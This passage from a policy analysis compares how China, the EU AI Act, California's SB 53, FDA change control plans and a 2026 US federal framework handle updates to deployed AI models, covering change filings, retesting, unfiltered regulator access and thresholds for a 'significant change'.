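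Both explanations are probably true of different parts of the market. Officials have strong reasons to watch a chatbot with tens of millions of users, and they deal regularly with its provider's staff. They are much less likely to follow every model change among the other services on a list of 1,245, so little policing is the better explanation for those services. Some of the missing cases may also involve no breach, because on the narrow reading of Article 24 a company can replace its model without amending its filing.

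### Evidence that could settle the question

The dates of change filings would be the most useful evidence of whether informal contact works. Amendments should cluster around new model releases if it does, and after campaigns and inspections if companies file only when someone checks. The CAC could publish these dates without revealing the contents of any filing.

Company records should also show whether anyone used the officials' test accounts after the filing. Regular use after major releases would be strong evidence of continuing supervision. Long periods without use would be some evidence against it, although officials could test the public version like any other user.

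Researchers could ask compliance staff in several provinces whether they contacted the local office after their last major model update, whether it asked for new test results, and whether it had ever brought up a change they hadn't reported. Anonymous answers from small companies would be particularly useful, because published accounts mostly concern well-known services.

The annual check of filing materials for companion services is a more direct test. The measures took effect in July 2026, so the first round could be complete by mid-2027. If officials compare the filings with the live products, finding few differences would make informal compliance more plausible, while finding many would mean companies have been updating their services without updating their filings. The sample may be small at first, since the CAC counted only one companion service among the 133 new filings in September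 and October.

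## Update rules in other jurisdictions and what China's experience offers them

Regulators outside China also have to decide when a changed AI system needs new scrutiny. Under EU law, this depends on how the change affects the system's compliance, purpose or risks. California requires developers to publish a new report, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get changes approved in advance. In 2026 the US federal government created a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it has not published the details.

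### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies often build products on them.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

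Suppose a company plans to retrain its recruitment software every three months on new applications. In the first assessment, it describes the retraining and sets limits for accuracy and for differences between groups of applicants. A retrained version within those limits needs no new assessment, because Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation. If the company starts selling the software to choose which employees to dismiss, it has to repeat the assessment because the purpose has changed. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement.

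For general-purpose models, the EU's rules depend on who makes the change. The European Commission (2025) explained its approach in guidelines in July 2025. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any further training by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, so a company that starts another such run has a new model, even if it keeps the old product name.

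Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that can't know or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, the law firm Slaughter and May gives this threshold as one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

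Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. A travel company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore not become a provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, but in China it would probably need a full generative AI filing.

The original provider has continuing duties. Many of the details are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models write a model report explaining to the Commission's AI Office why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They have to update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example after further training materially changes the model's abilities or after a serious incident.

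If the provider deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Each update includes a changelog with a version number and date. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a separate section on these updates.

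### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the statute's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards this total, so an update alone can bring a model under the law. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would raise its total to 1.1 × 10^26.

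A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. State officials do not test the model.

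The law requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report, but does not itself define "substantially modified". The Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a developer that breaks its own framework. Because the framework is published, the public can compare a developer's releases with its criterion, but the developer could choose a very lenient criterion.

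No agency can quickly replace these criteria with a common one. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation, but the final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California also collects some information that the public does not see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A new model can appear in these summaries before anyone outside the company uses it. China's generative AI measures, by contrast, exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and the Legislature's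 *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

### The FDA's change control plans

Under the FDA's ordinary rules, the maker of a medical device needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data could need one after every retraining. The maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in the first marketing application so that the FDA authorises them together with the device, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

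A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes, and the second is a protocol for making them, including how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks. The planned changes generally have to keep the device within its intended use.

For example, the maker of software that detects fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of images, without more false alarms. The maker could then release the new version without asking the FDA again only if it met that requirement. Adding tumour detection would probably require a new submission.

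The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory specialist, found in *Small Change* that it differed little from the draft, apart from a broader title that covers all AI-enabled device software instead of only machine learning. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new submission is selling an unauthorised version of the device, and the FDA can seek seizure of the device or a court order against the company.

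### The US federal framework

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up voluntary government access to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

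The order also doesn't mention updates. It covers "model(s) under development", which could include the successor to a model already on sale. A fine-tune or repair of a released model fits less well, because the 30 days run back from a planned release to trusted partners, who may already have the model.

The detailed framework could settle this, but the government has not published it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed at the White House, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This would reduce the risk that officials test one version and the public receives another, but only for the first release.

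In September, a second Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who summed up the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered as unanswered.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 records, mostly emails, that identify trusted partners for early access (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). Officials were therefore already applying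 the system to particular models, but the list does not show whether any of those models was an update.

Recent practice suggests that at least some successor models count. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. GPT-5.6 appears from its version number to be a further step in an existing series. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes this case and the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models on 12 June. Those models returned on 1 July. Neither case shows how officials would treat a fine-tune that keeps the same model name.

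### The five regimes compared

The EU has two rows because its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models differ so much.

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Who tests | What the public sees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Change in filed information; "important" model update for retesting | Change filing within ten working days after the change; retest "after" the update | Provider; officials also test before the first launch | Service name, company, place and filing number | Correction order, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan or suspension |
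| EU, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | New assessment before the modified system goes on the market | Provider, or an outside body for some systems | Entry in an EU database for many systems | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk justification no longer holds (code of practice) | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise within a reasonable time | Provider, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Summary of the model report where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Same maximum fine, for breaches of the Act |
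| California | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at deployment | Developer | Transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| FDA | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | New submission before release; planned changes need none | Device maker, under a protocol the FDA has authorised | Summary of the authorised device, usually mentioning the plan | Seizure, court order or other action against an unauthorised device |
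| US federal framework | New covered frontier model; updates unclear | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government, with voluntary access | Executive order only | None in the order; export controls in June 2026 |

China is the only one of the five whose general rule lets a provider change a service first and report the change afterwards. It also has the smallest fine, but officials can keep a first version offline until they accept it. This makes its system strict at launch and much looser afterwards. The FDA instead uses the first review to decide which later changes the maker may carry out on its own.

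### An identifier that users can look up

A person who sees a filing number in a Chinese app can use it to look up the responsible company. California requires a report on the developer's website, but a user of another company's app may not know which developer to look for. Displaying a number in the app that links to the report would solve this with little effort.

The Chinese number stays the same when the model changes, which is an obvious weakness. Other regulators could require the linked page to list each version in use, its release date and the date of its last safety assessment. If a company replaced its model in June and the latest assessment dated from March, a journalist or an app store could notice the gap without seeing confidential documents.

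Companies may run several versions at once, for example when they try out an update on 5 percent of users. A single version number would then be wrong for some people, but a page listing all of them would be accurate for everyone. A more serious problem is that users may take an official-looking number as proof of safety. China's police have had to point out that a filing is not proof of safety. The label should therefore use a neutral word such as "record", and the page should state who did the tests.

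### Access without the filters

Chinese officials receive one test account with the company's added content filters and one without. Comparing the two helps them check updates, because a stronger filter can hide a less safe model. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's unfiltered answers to a set of test questions are unsafe, and filters reduce this to 1 percent. After an update, the unfiltered figure rises to 15 percent, but the company improves its filters and users still see 1 percent. An official who tested only the public version would notice no change, although anyone who got around the filters would get three times as many unsafe answers as before.

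The EU comes closest among the other regimes. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code. The US order provides for access before release but does not specify whether officials receive a version without safeguards.

Such access also creates a security risk. Criminals and foreign spies would value an unfiltered account for a model that can find software flaws, and a regulator's office may be easier to break into than an AI company's. The order partly addresses this risk by requiring protections for cybersecurity, confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider misuse. Officials could also run their tests on the company's premises and take away only the results.

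Regulators should test models without filters, even though some developers would argue that this is unfair because the filters are part of the product. That argument is a good reason to test the filtered version too. Regulators' access also has to switch to the new model whenever a developer replaces the old one. The guide for companies in Guangzhou does not ensure this, so a regulator that copied it exactly could still be testing a retired model a year later.

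### Retesting after an update

China's national standard requires providers to have a procedure for reassessing safety after important updates, which is a sensible minimum. But the provider decides which updates are important, and nobody outside the company has to see the results. The EU code is stricter about timing, since a signatory must assess a deliberate change before releasing it if the change would undermine its risk justification. The FDA's plans add test conditions that the maker can't adjust after seeing the results.

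A regulator could combine these ideas by having a chatbot company agree, before launch, on a set of tests and the largest decline in results it may release without further review. For each update, the company would run the tests on the old and new versions. An ordinary update could then go out the same day, while a large rise in answers that help with cyberattacks would lead to further review.

Urgent repairs need an exception, because retesting first would keep the faulty model in use for longer. They should go live at once, with test results due soon afterwards. China's ten-working-day period would work better for this than for a complete replacement of the model.

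Chatbots also differ from fracture detectors in having no single task. A maker can list most of the ways its X-ray software might fail, but nobody can predict everything people will ask a chatbot, so an agreed set of tests will miss some new abilities. Adding a new tool, such as the ability to run programs or make payments, should require a fresh assessment even if the chatbot's scores on the existing tests stay the same.

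### Light registration for applications

Application registration gives Chinese officials a list of products that depend on filed models. If a supplier's update was faulty, officials could use such a list to find the affected products, provided each entry named the current model.

Small companies would bear much of the burden. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that government licensing of AI can end up protecting established companies and keeping out new ones. The argument is about government vetting, which is much more demanding than registration, but the concern applies to registration too. Even a short procedure may strain a two-person company if, as in China, it includes keyword lists, test questions and a wait of several weeks.

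Most of the benefit doesn't depend on those parts. An online form with the product's name, its operator and the model it calls would be enough to trace a faulty update. The duty could apply only to products with more than a certain number of users. Suppliers could provide the information instead, since they know which customers pay for their interface. This would not work for open models that users download.

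The Chinese system also doesn't clearly require the supplier to tell the application's operator about an update. Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closer, since it requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical information up to date and make it available to companies that build on them. A registration scheme would be more useful if suppliers had to tell operators about updates, because an operator that doesn't know about an update can't correct its entry or retest its product.

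### The cost of an undefined "significant change"

China does not define a significant model change, which makes its other rules less effective. A careful company may ask its local office about an update while a competitor releases a similar one without asking, and both may be acting lawfully. The public record contains almost no changed filings, which is also hard to interpret without a definition.

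Any precise definition will miss some important changes. Compute is easy to count, but fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute that would meet the EU's one-third threshold. The EU uses that threshold to decide who becomes a provider, and it would work badly as a general test of risk. Definitions based on a change's effects are closer to what regulators care about, but a company may not know those effects until it has tested the model.

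A precise rule also encourages companies to stay just below the limit. Suppose a regulator requires a review whenever an update raises the share of unsafe answers by half. A company releases five updates, each of which raises the share by 20 percent:

2% × 1.2^5 ≈ 5%

No single update triggers a review, although unsafe answers have become about two and a half times as common. If the rule instead compares each version with the last fully reviewed one, the third update triggers a review, because unsafe answers are by then about 1.73 times as common (1.2^3). The choice of which version to compare against therefore matters as much as the size of the limit.

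These problems are reasons to use several triggers, including new functions, a new pre-training run and a marked decline in test results. California's approach, under which companies publish their own criterion and face a penalty for ignoring it, is a useful fallback for the remaining cases. There could still be disagreement, but outsiders would at least know which standard a company claims to follow.

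### Whether procedures built for censorship can transfer

The Chinese system developed from control over political content, and its officials have wide discretion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China turned registration into licensing and now has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products can output. It warns that vetting by the US government could begin with justifiable aims and develop the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions.

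China's experience supports part of this warning, since officials came to require that generative AI filings be accepted before launch even though Article 24 had not changed. If another country copied the whole procedure, its regulators could keep a chatbot offline without ever issuing a refusal.

Supporters of borrowing from China can reply that the procedures do not depend on these aims. A version list works the same way whether the tests check for insults to national heroes or for help with biological weapons. The FDA has no interest in political speech, yet it makes companies plan and test their updates, and the EU code requires dated changelogs. Regulators could adopt the useful steps and write different tests.

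This reply is convincing for public identifiers, version records and notices from suppliers to their customers, because officials need little discretion to check whether a company has published a date or sent a notice. It is less convincing for tests and unfiltered access, since whoever writes the test questions decides what counts as a fault. A later government could add political questions to a test that originally covered cyberattacks, and companies would already have the procedure in place.

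Companies in China may also comply partly because the regulator has discretion. They hand over keyword lists and unfiltered accounts because they can't launch otherwise. A regulator without the power to block a launch might receive less, or receive it later. It would need clear legal duties and fines large enough to make companies comply, which the Chinese filing rules lack.

Courts could limit abuse in countries where companies can realistically sue the government. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that American courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system for AI models if no statute plausibly supported it. But the events of June 2026 show how a government can avoid such a ruling. The Commerce Department used existing export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI then limited its launch in response to a request, so in its case there was no order for a court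 to review.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. For updates, a law could also limit the subjects officials may test, require written reasons for any objection and let the company release the new version if officials miss a deadline. With these limits, a regulator could use unfiltered access to check whether an update has made a model dangerously worse, without gaining general power over the opinions expressed in its output.
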